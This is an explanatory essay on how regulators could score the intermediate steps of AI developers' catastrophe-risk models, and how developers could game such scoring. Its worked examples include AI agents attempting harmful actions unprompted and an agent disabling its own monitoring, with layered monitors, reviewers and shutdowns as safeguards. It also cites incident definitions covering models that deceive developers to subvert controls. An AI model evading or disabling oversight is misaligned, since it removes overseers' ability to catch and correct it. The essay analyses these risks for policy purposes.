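# Scoring the intermediate quantities of AI developers' catastrophe risk models

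## How a catastrophe estimate is split into parts, and which parts can be scored

Companies that build the most capable AI systems try to assess how likely those systems are to contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a system that escapes its developer's control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now in committee, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Events of that size are rare, so there is almost no record to check a developer's estimate of their likelihood against.

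Suppose a developer estimates that its systems have a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Experience can hardly show that this estimate is wrong. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.999 if the developer is right and 0.90 if the true chance is one in a hundred, so they favour the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. The factor would take about 300 such years to reach 20, a fair standard for strong evidence. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the higher figure by a factor of 100, but regulators want the estimate so that they can act before one happens.

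One way around this is for the developer to submit its intermediate steps along with the result. A decomposed risk model writes the estimate as a chain or tree of events, from frequent ones to ones that have never happened, and gives each step a rate or probability. A regulator can check the developer's numbers for the frequent events against records. It is much less clear what the regulator can infer from good scores on the early steps about the later ones, and above all about how well the developer's safeguards work. No regulator is known to run such a scheme for AI, and no published proposal seems to work one out in full.

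### Event trees

Engineers have long used this technique. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and follows the safety systems and operators in order, branching on whether each succeeds or fails. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

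Both tools need a scenario and numbers to go with it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to the scenario. They add that most public estimates in AI only measure what a model can do. A score on a test of biological knowledge, for example, is an input to a risk model, not an estimate of how often people will be harmed.

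Suppose a company offers an AI model to the public. The figures below are invented, and chosen to give the one in ten thousand from the opening example.

| Step | Stated figure | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who means harm asks the model for real help with a biological weapon | 1,000 per year | 1,000 |
| An automatic filter misses the request, and the model answers | 1 in 100 | 10 |
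| Staff who review conversations miss it too | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| The person uses the answer and causes serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |

The request is the precursor: an observable event that could be the first step towards a catastrophe but usually is not. Each later step is a link, with a probability that holds given that the step before it has happened. For the filter and the staff, that probability is the safeguard failure probability. Multiplying down the column gives

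1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 catastrophes per year.

A real model has many pathways, and the developer adds them up. An AI agent working inside the company might, without anyone asking, take a harmful action 20 times a year. If a monitoring program misses one such action in 20, a human check misses one in 50 of the remainder, and one in 1,000 of those does serious harm, this second pathway contributes 0.00002, and the total becomes 0.00012. In general,

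catastrophe rate = sum over pathways of (precursor rate × link 1 × link 2 × … × last link).

At rates this low the yearly rate and the yearly probability of at least one catastrophe are practically the same number.

The phrase "given that the step before it has happened" matters because the review staff see only the harmful requests that fooled the filter, and a request well disguised as vaccine research may fool both. If the staff miss one in ten of these harder cases, the first pathway comes to one in a thousand per year, ten times the stated figure. Engineers call this common-cause failure, when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Touzet and colleagues find that the public literature on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies. Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues describe as one of the two leading approaches, make them explicit by showing which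 events depend on which, though experts still have to supply the conditional probabilities and often find that hard.

The sum also omits the risk from any pathway missing from the list. Classical reactor analysis assumes that engineers can name most of the ways a plant can fail. Jackson and colleagues think that assumption fits language models poorly, since people use them in open-ended settings and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Even if every listed link scored well, the list could still be missing pathways.

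### Proper scoring rules

To grade a stated probability, a regulator needs a formula that compares it with what happened. The formula should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cares only about the score expects to do best by stating the probability they believe. Two such rules are in common use. Both use p for the stated probability of an event and produce a penalty, so lower scores are better.

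The quadratic rule, or Brier score, takes x as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

penalty = (p − x)²

Suppose the developer believes that the filter misses one request in ten but states one in a hundred. Given that belief, it should expect a penalty per request of 0.1 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0981. If it had stated one in ten, it would expect a penalty of 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.0900. The difference, 0.0081, is the square of the gap between the belief and the statement. This is true for any belief and statement, so a developer can't lower its expected penalty by stating a number it doesn't believe.

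The logarithmic rule uses the natural logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

penalty = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

With the same belief and the same false statement, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 4.605 + 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.470. An honest statement would have an expected penalty of 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ in how they treat small probabilities, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose an event occurs after one developer gave it a chance of one in a hundred and another gave it one in ten thousand. The quadratic penalties are 0.980 and 0.9998, nearly the same, while the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of zero would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic rule is therefore the more natural choice for safety work, although it lets one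 surprise outweigh years of ordinary results.

Both rules require a numerical probability. One framework that Jackson and colleagues review, an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI, uses bands of risk, whereas reactor analysts would give point probabilities. Bands may well be the more candid way to report a guess, but a regulator could not score them until someone had assigned them probabilities.

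The condition "with no other stake" fails for a developer whose product launch depends on a low number. A difference of 0.14 in expected score will not outweigh a stake that large. A scoring scheme influences developers through the consequences the regulator attaches to the score, such as a fine, a wider safety margin or a public ranking.

### Scoring one link at a time

The logarithmic rule has a further property that suits it to chains. The probability of a whole course of events is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

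−ln(link 1 × link 2 × …) = −ln(link 1) − ln(link 2) − …

The developer's model gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 that the filter misses a request and the staff catch it. If that happens, the logarithmic rule gives a penalty of 4.615. Scoring the two forecasts separately gives penalties of 4.605 for the filter and 0.010 for the staff, which add up to the same 4.615. A regulator can therefore score each link separately, or assign the links to different examiners, without changing the total. The quadratic rule can also score each link, but its separate penalties do not in general add up to the penalty for the whole sequence.

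Scoring the precursor rate requires a version of the rule for counts. If requests arrive independently, the penalty for stating a rate r and then seeing n requests is r − n × ln(r), plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. In a year that brought 1,000 requests, a developer that stated 500 would receive a penalty 193 higher than one that stated 1,000, which is a very large difference. Real requests probably come in bursts, such as when a trick for getting past the filter spreads online, and a fair rule would have to allow for that.

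The links are graded at different rates, because a regulator can grade a conditional forecast only when its condition occurs. Every request tests the filter, but only requests that the filter misses test the staff, and only those that the staff also miss test the harm estimate. Suppose a year goes as the table predicts, with the filter stopping 990 requests and the staff catching the other ten. The filter link receives a penalty of 56.0 over 1,000 gradings, the staff link receives 0.10 over ten, and the harm link receives none because it is never graded. The developer's score for the year would be the same whether it had put the probability of harm at one in a thousand, one in a million or one in two. The rules of probability don't prevent this, since they fix the product once the developer has stated the links but let it choose any probability for an ungraded link.

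Even the staff link's scores are misleading in the short run. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a hundred, as in the table, and the developer states one in a thousand. In about nine years out of ten, the staff catch all ten requests and the developer's penalty is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the true figure, so the understatement looks like slightly better forecasting. In a year when the staff miss one request, the penalty is 6.9 for the stated figure and 4.7 for the true one. The true figure still has the lower penalty on average, but it can take many years of scores to show this.

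When a developer improves its filter, fewer requests reach its staff, which is good for safety but gives the regulator less evidence about the staff.

### Three tests of a scorable link

A link is worth scoring if it happens often enough, someone other than the developer can see the outcome, and the outcome comes soon enough to matter.

How frequent the occasions must be depends on the size of the error the regulator wants to catch. If a safeguard actually fails one time in a hundred and the developer states one in a thousand, the evidence against the statement takes about 210 occasions, on average, to reach a factor of 20. If the developer states one in two hundred, it takes about 1,500. The filter gets 1,000 requests a year, so exposing the larger understatement would take under three months and the smaller one a year and a half. The staff see ten requests a year, so exposing the same two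 errors would take about 20 years and about 150 years. For the harm link, an occasion comes once in ten years, and exposing a tenfold understatement would take some 21,000 years.

Even the first step is hard to observe. Precursors are frequent, but whether a request is one depends on the intention behind it, which conversation logs don't record. Biology students and novelists also ask alarming questions. To keep the developer from controlling both the forecast and the outcome, someone has to fix a definition before the counting starts, and an outsider has to apply it to a sample of the logs.

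The filter's logs record what it stopped, but its misses are discovered mainly when staff find them. Ten discovered misses in 1,000 requests suggest a failure rate of 1 in 100. But if staff overlook half of the dangerous requests that reach them, the filter missed twenty, its failure rate is 1 in 50, and ten dangerous answers a year go out unnoticed. The filter's score therefore depends partly on how well staff catch its misses, even though the filter is the best-observed step. The staff's own failure rate is harder to measure, because a request that gets past them leaves no sign of the error unless harm follows or someone reviews old conversations. People would notice an attack, but investigators might never trace it to a particular answer from a particular model.

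The last test is whether the outcome is known soon enough for the score to be useful. The outcome of a request or a filter decision is known within seconds, and that of a review within days. A weapon could take a year or more to build after the model has helped. By then the developer may have replaced the model and both safeguards, so the score would apply to a system no longer in use.

In this example, the precursor rate and the filter pass all three tests if an outsider can sample the logs. The staff link fails the frequency test and mostly fails the visibility test, and harm fails all three. Testers can create more chances for both safeguards to fail by sending their own requests, though these may not resemble an attacker's.

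### What the rules ask for now

Lawmakers have started to require developers to assess catastrophic risk, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit all leave the method largely unspecified.

The EU goes furthest. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Measure 3.3 of the safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to model each systemic risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the measure does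 not define. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros, a word such as "moderate", or a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, so a developer can comply without giving a numerical probability.

Neither measure provides for checking an estimate against later events. The closest provision is in Measure 4.1, which requires signatories to build in a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but the developer itself weighs that accuracy. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* does bring in some of the data such a check would need, because signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. A near miss is an event that got past one safeguard before a later one stopped it, and the staff in the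 example produce ten a year.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make rules under it, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the act closely matches the Californian law in many respects. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Such a threshold marks the capability level at which a model could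 become dangerous. SB 53 does not require developers to state how probable the danger is. Because the two laws are similar, New York probably won't require this either, unless the new office adds it to its rules.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws it would displace. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties, and went to two committees. Under the bill's first definition, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Comparing expected values in this way would seem to require numbers, but the bill's provisions on frameworks and developers' reports do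 not require any. Developers would have to identify thresholds, have a third party assess how effective their mitigation is, and send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would have access to unredacted records and have to report at least every six months. This organisation could in principle sample the filter's logs.

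The bill's incident reports would be less useful for scoring. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarises such incidents as theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. A weapons request that the filter missed but the staff caught would not qualify, so in the running example the regulator would hear about only the last link.

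The U.S. House of Representatives bill forbids knowingly inaccurate statements in a developer's published reports but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer guesses low on a part of the estimate that nobody can score, it would be hard to show that the guess was made in bad faith or was unreasonable. The bill's text may still change. On 19 November 2026, Targeted News Service carried an announcement that Representative Trahan had released a summary of an updated version, with the full bill to follow.

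## What the coherence requirement lets a developer change: a worked example

A legal ban on false statements does little to constrain a developer's stated risk of catastrophe, because nobody can score that number. Coherence is the statistical term for the requirement that the developer's numbers fit together. Even if the developer has to report its precursors accurately, coherence only stops it from stating a risk that is too high, so a regulator can't rely on coherence to keep the developer from understating the risk.

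### What coherence demands

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) treats a forecast as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event. The forecast is coherent if some probability distribution assigns those same numbers to the events. In a coherent forecast, an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Every catastrophe in a developer's chain starts with a precursor, so the chance of a catastrophe through that chain can't exceed the chance of a precursor.

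The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti began the study of what incoherence costs a forecaster, using the quadratic rule. Predd and colleagues prove the result for every continuous proper scoring rule: for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that receives a lower total penalty whatever happens. Suppose a developer gives a 10 per cent chance that one of its AI agents will disable its own monitoring this year, and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that starts with such an incident. These numbers are incoherent. Under the quadratic rule, stating 15 per cent for both events is better in every case:

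| What happens | Penalty for 0.10 and 0.20 | Penalty for 0.15 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| An incident but no catastrophe | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| An incident and a catastrophe | 1.450 | 1.445 |

The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the others, and the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of these points. An incoherent forecast lies outside that region. The nearest point inside the region is closer to every possible outcome than the incoherent forecast is, and a smaller distance means a smaller penalty. The quadratic rule uses the square of ordinary distance, and other proper rules have their own measures. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) states that a forecaster whose numbers are not probabilities can always find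 probabilities that score strictly better.

The theorem also states that no other forecast beats a coherent one in every case, even if the coherent one is dishonest. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred, but a developer reports 10 per cent for the incident and one in a million for the catastrophe. Its forecast is coherent, and in any year without a catastrophe it scores better than a forecast of 10 per cent and one in a hundred.

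The total penalty is a sum over the events that the regulator scores. Predd and colleagues show that the regulator may use a different proper rule for each event, so it could weight the catastrophe forecast a million times as heavily as the others. It can't give that forecast a weight of zero, which would amount to leaving it unscored, because strict dominance can fail when a rule gives every report the same score. Without a score for the catastrophe, the incoherent pair 0.10 and 0.20 receives the same penalty as 0.10 paired with any other number.

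A regulator could check a filing's coherence by arithmetic and reject it if it fails. But if the developer submits its links as conditional probabilities, the filing will always pass, because multiplying the precursor's probability by any number from 0 to 1 gives a coherent total. The developer can therefore state any risk of catastrophe from zero up to the probability of the scored precursor.

The ceiling can also be too high to constrain the developer's estimate of catastrophe risk. In the biological-weapons example, the regulator could score the estimates of 1,000 requests a year and a filter that misses one in a hundred. Ten requests a year would then get past the filter, so the ceiling would be ten catastrophes a year, while the developer's stated figure is 0.0001.

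### The developer's best report

How a developer would use this freedom depends on what it gains from a low figure. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, covering one pathway in one year. The precursor is a serious incident, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, with true probability p. If an incident occurs, the remaining safeguards fail with probability q, causing a catastrophe, so the true risk is p × q. The developer knows p and q and reports them as r and s.

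The regulator scores only r, with the quadratic rule. Misstating a probability raises the expected penalty by the square of the gap, so dishonesty about the incident costs k(r − p)², where k sets how heavily the score counts. The developer also bears a cost c × r × s, which rises with the risk it reports, because a higher figure brings a delayed launch, a wider safety margin or more inspections. Leaving out a constant that the developer can't influence,

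payoff = −k(r − p)² − c·r·s

The best r is where the slope of the payoff in r is zero, so −2k(r − p) − c·s = 0 and

best r = p − c·s/(2k)

or zero if that is negative. The slope in s is −c·r, which is below zero for any positive r. The developer therefore always gains by lowering s, and its best s is the lowest value the regulator will accept. The true q does not appear in the payoff at all, so the developer would file the same report whether its safeguards were excellent or useless.

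Let p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, which makes the true risk 0.01, and let k = 1 and c = 2.

| Report | r | s | Reported risk | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0200 |
| Best report if s must be 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.0175 |
| Best report if s may fall to 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.000199 | 0.0004 |

When the regulator fixes s at the true value, the developer lowers its precursor forecast and understates the risk by a quarter. When the developer can choose s, it no longer needs to distort the number the regulator can check, so it reports the precursor almost honestly and understates the risk about fiftyfold. A regulator that ranked developers by their precursor scores would put the developer that chose s well ahead, since its excess penalty is 0.000001, compared with 0.0025 for the other.

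Raising k, the weight on the score, solves the problem only when s is fixed. With s fixed at 0.05, raising k from 1 to 10 moves the best r from 0.15 to 0.195. Raising k to 100 moves r to 0.1995 and the reported risk to 0.009975, close to the true value of 0.01. If s can fall to 0.001, raising k from 1 to 100 moves r from 0.199 to 0.19999, but the reported risk rises only from 0.000199 to about 0.0002.

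The result also holds when the cost doesn't rise smoothly. Many safety frameworks use thresholds, so suppose instead that the regulator blocks a launch if the reported risk exceeds 0.001. With s fixed at 0.05, the developer would have to cut r to 0.02 to meet the limit, which would worsen its expected score by 0.0324. If it can also choose s, it can report the true value of r, 0.20, set s to 0.005, and launch without worsening its score.

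A developer doesn't have to lie either, because experts disagree so much about links of this kind that it can choose a low figure that a well-informed person sincerely holds. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. A three-premise version of his argument gave about 5 per cent, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares put his own numbers on the same three premises and got 77 per cent. The record of banks is the best evidence on whether companies with a stake in the answer choose the convenient end of such a range.

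### Splitting the unscored link

The regulator might respond by setting a minimum probability for each link. Suppose the minimum is 0.05, which in the example is the true probability that "the remaining safeguards fail". The developer can then split that link into three: the alarm fails, the operator doesn't notice, and the shutdown doesn't work. If each gets the minimum of 0.05, the three multiply to 0.000125, and the reported risk falls to about 0.000025, which is 1/400 of the true risk. The developer can also understate the risk without using low numbers. Six links at 0.5 each multiply to 1 in 64, less than a third of the original link's true probability of 1 in 20.

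An honest split would leave the product unchanged. If the three safeguards are prone to common-cause failure, the honest figures might be 0.06, 0.90 and 0.93, which multiply to 0.05. But a regulator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the developer made each one conditional on the steps before it.

Forecasters have argued for a decade about whether this method misleads even people who use it sincerely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that listing stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost any event look unlikely. For example, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination, based on six stages at 50 per cent each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25 per cent chance, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent. Yudkowsky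 thinks that people imagining a late stage don't update enough on the surprising success of the earlier ones. He thinks people also overlook other routes to the outcome and prefer middling probabilities. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Soares applied this to Carlsmith's report. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 per cent for the six premises in the report and 12.5 per cent for the three in its appendix. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Soares also made his own estimates, and his answer fell from 77 per cent with three steps to 69 per cent with six, although he was alert to the problem.

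The case for the method is that some outcomes do need many things to happen. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks arguments have a true degree of "conjunctiveness" that a good breakdown should capture, and his report warns that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends his estimate of the chance that a person frozen after death could be revived, which Yudkowsky had attacked. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities throughout. He concedes that it is hard to imagine having seen several unlikely steps succeed, but he thinks a breakdown usually beats a single guess. He points out that businesses use breakdowns with fair success to predict how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. A comment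 under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalls that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Splitting can also push a risk estimate up. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99 per cent sounds reasonable for any single year. Multiplied together, those figures imply a 63 per cent chance of extinction. The estimate goes up here because the steps lead to survival. In a developer's risk model the steps lead to disaster, so the same error pushes the estimate down.

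Both sides rely mostly on examples, so it remains unclear how badly the method misleads sincere forecasters. A regulator has the narrower worry that a developer could misuse the method. There is little disagreement that this is possible, and Kaufman accepts that misuse can make an event look much less likely than it is. As a check, the regulator could ask the developer to estimate the same risk in fewer steps, as Carlsmith does in his appendix. A large difference between the two estimates would reveal careless splitting, but a developer that wanted a particular total could make them agree.

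### Leaving out pathways

A developer can lower the total without changing any link by listing fewer pathways. The shorter list is still coherent. Its total is a valid probability for a narrower event, a catastrophe by one of the listed pathways, even if the developer presents it as the whole risk.

In the payoff model, leaving a pathway out is better for the developer than shading a number. If the regulator holds s at 0.05, the developer's best report on a listed pathway gives it a payoff of −0.0175. Omitting the pathway gives a payoff of zero, because there is no forecast to score and no reported risk to penalize. Omission is better at any positive s, since the best payoff from a listed pathway is always below zero.

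Sincere modellers leave pathways out too. Carlsmith calls his own figures lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all his premises being true. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for instance, or build one out of scientific curiosity. In his exchange with Soares, he doubts that such cases account for most of the probability. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to get a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Harms notes that the blogger separately gave 8 per cent to people misusing AI, about three times the result for misalignment. Harms would also include a gradual loss of human influence, and dangers that nobody has thought of.

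A regulator can require an estimate for everything the model doesn't list, but it can't score that estimate either. Even a forecaster who is trying to be accurate may struggle to make one. Kaufman's first model had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

### Scoring the years without a catastrophe

An obvious reply is that the last link does have an outcome every year. Either a catastrophe happens or it doesn't, so the regulator could score the developer's total directly. Suppose the true risk is 0.01 and the developer reports 0.0001. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are:

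| | Report of 0.01 (true) | Report of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Year without a catastrophe | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Year with a catastrophe | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Expected penalty | 0.056 | 0.092 |

As with the staff link, an honest developer has the lower expected penalty, but one that understates its risk scores better in 99 years out of 100, because it is penalized for understating only when a catastrophe happens. After a decade, it still has the better score about nine times in ten. A regulator could shorten the average wait for a catastrophe to five years by pooling the scores of 20 equally risky developers, but understatement would still score better until a catastrophe happened.

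The penalty for that one bad year would have to be very large, because the incentive depends on it. Suppose each percentage point of reported risk costs a developer $10 million a year in delays and precautions. For the report that minimizes the developer's expected costs to be within a tenth of the true risk, the regulator would have to charge about $9 billion for each point of logarithmic penalty. A developer that reported 0.009 would then owe some $80 million in a quiet year and about $42 billion after a catastrophe. The regulator could refund the quiet-year charge as a fixed sum without changing the incentive, but not the $42 billion, which few companies could pay while also facing claims from the victims. A company that expects to go bankrupt at a much smaller sum has correspondingly less reason to report honestly.

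The quadratic rule avoids enormous penalties, but it gives the developer almost no incentive to report truthfully here, because the expected penalty is only 0.0001 higher for the false report than for the true one.

### Forecasters with other interests

The worked example is a case of a more general problem, in which forecasters care what decision their forecast leads to. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates this problem with a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Under an ordinary scoring rule, this forecaster may not report honestly. Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, a payment that, combined with the forecaster's private benefit, behaves like a proper scoring rule.

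The regulator could cancel the cost of reporting risk by paying the developer c·r·s. The payoff would then be −k(r − p)², and the developer would report the precursor honestly. But its payoff would no longer depend on s, so it would have no reason either to understate the safeguard failure probability or to report it truthfully. Any error in the regulator's estimate of c would again give the developer a reason to misreport s. If the payment were even 1 per cent too small, the developer would want to report the lowest s it could, and if it were too large, the highest. Paying companies more when they report more danger would probably also be hard to defend in public.

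Regulators will rarely know c exactly. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who is unsure of the forecaster's interests cannot in general guarantee honesty, but can limit how far the report strays from the forecaster's belief. The limit is tighter when the total payoff curves more sharply around the honest report, and this curvature matters most near the points where the decision would change. A regulator could apply this to the precursor by making the score curve most sharply around the regulator's own thresholds. The payoff for the unscored link has no curvature, so nothing limits how far that report can stray.

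Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a developer forecasts many incidents, its regulator may insist on tighter controls, which then reduce the number of incidents. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring forecast then generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. In their simulations of a simple case with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For a yes-or-no event, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible for forecasts over more than two outcomes. Scoring a chain one link at a time keeps each question to yes or no, which may avoid part of this problem.

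Audits are another possible remedy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that when experts can influence the event, strictly proper rules fail to make honesty the best policy, even if lying carries an expected penalty. The paper finds a simple class of rules that succeeds, but it assumes that the chance of an audit grows with the gap between the forecast and the true probability. It acknowledges that this assumption builds in some knowledge of the truth. The regulator lacks that knowledge about a safeguard that has hardly ever faced a real test.

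Risk-averse forecasters tend to shade their reports towards even odds. For a rare event that means upwards, the opposite of the effect of a stake in a low number. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75 per cent chance of success. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to 100, an honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50 per cent earns a certain 75, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers. With Liu and Saona's type of utility function and a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, a forecaster who thought catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance would do best to report about 2.5 per cent.

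This caution won't offset a developer's interest in a low figure for its safeguards, because an unscored report carries no risk of a bad score. The known remedies for risk aversion also depend on seeing the outcome. A regulator that knows the forecaster's attitude to risk can adjust the payments for it. Otherwise, fixed payments can generally reveal only whether the forecaster thinks an event more likely than not, which is useless for a catastrophe. Lotteries over fixed prizes can elicit an exact probability, but the odds of winning must still depend on the outcome.

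Liu and Saona also ask whether forecasters will do the research a good forecast requires, since even a proper rule may pay too little to cover its cost. In the worked example, research into the precursor helps the developer choose r, but the best s is the same whatever q is, so a developer that cared only about this payoff would spend nothing on finding out how often its safeguards fail.

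## When near misses and tests constrain the safeguard estimate

In the payoff model, a developer could state any safeguard failure probability, because nothing the regulator scored depended on it. The developer loses this freedom if the same probability must also predict countable events, such as near misses. Each near miss shows how a later safeguard performed after an earlier one failed. Deliberate tests can supply more of these events, and a regulator can choose how many to run.

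### Counting near misses

Suppose a developer's AI agents attempt 200 harmful actions a year. An automatic monitor checks every action, a human reviewer checks whatever the monitor lets through, and an emergency shutdown is the last safeguard. Each safeguard actually fails one time in ten. The developer reports the monitor's failure rate honestly but claims that the reviewer and the shutdown each fail only one time in a hundred.

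| Safeguard | Actions that reach it per year | Expected failures at the true rate | Expected failures at the developer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Shutdown | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

If the developer's figure for the reviewer were right, the chance of two or more failures among 20 actions would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 per cent. Exactly two failures favour the true figure over the claimed one by a factor of 18, so a single year can come close to strong evidence. Luck may still protect the developer for a while. A reviewer who fails one time in ten has a 39 per cent chance of missing at most one action in 20.

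The reviewer's figure is also a factor in the catastrophe estimate, so dividing it by ten divides both that estimate and the near-miss forecast by ten. The regulator can score only the forecast, but the developer must use the same figure in both to be coherent.

Suppose the "remaining safeguards" in the payoff model also handle 20 lesser incidents a year, and the regulator scores s on each of them with the same quadratic rule and weight. The developer's best report is then 0.158 for the precursor and 0.042 for the safeguards, against true values of 0.20 and 0.05. This understates the risk by about a third, compared with fiftyfold when s was unscored.

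Several pathways can provide evidence about the reviewer's failure probability. If the same staff review both agents' actions and users' requests for weapons, and the developer must state one failure probability for both, every case of either kind counts towards the score.

Only two actions a year reach the shutdown, so the regulator would need ten years to learn as much about the shutdown as it learns about the reviewer in one. The agents would have to attempt 2,000 actions a year for 20 to reach the shutdown, and 20,000 for 20 to reach a fourth safeguard. Each safeguard stops nine actions in ten, so getting the same evidence about the next one takes ten times as many attempts. If each safeguard failed only one time in a hundred, it would take a hundred times as many.

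### A separate figure for severe cases

A developer can avoid the near-miss score by stating two figures for the same safeguard. It might concede that reviewers miss one ordinary case in ten but claim that they miss only one severe case in a thousand, because people pay more attention when the danger is obvious. The two figures can be consistent with each other. But if one harmful action in 200 is severe, a severe action reaches the reviewer only about once in ten years, so the severe-case figure, which is the one that matters for catastrophe, can again hardly be scored.

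The developer may have a point. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) observes that a safety system's failure probabilities under normal and accident conditions will generally differ. Copulas are functions that join separate probability distributions into one, so an analyst can use evidence about one probability to update the other. The analyst still has to choose how strongly to link them, and a developer making this choice could link them so weakly that near misses barely affected its severe-case figure.

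Safeguards could also fail more often against people who attempt something catastrophic, because such people may be more skilled and more patient than ordinary rule-breakers. A regulator could reasonably require developers to assume at least the ordinary failure rate for severe cases unless they have test results that justify a lower one.

### Common-cause failure

The developer can also choose how far its safeguards fail together. Engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. Let q be the failure probability of each of two safeguards, and let β be the share of failures that come from a cause that defeats both. Then

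chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

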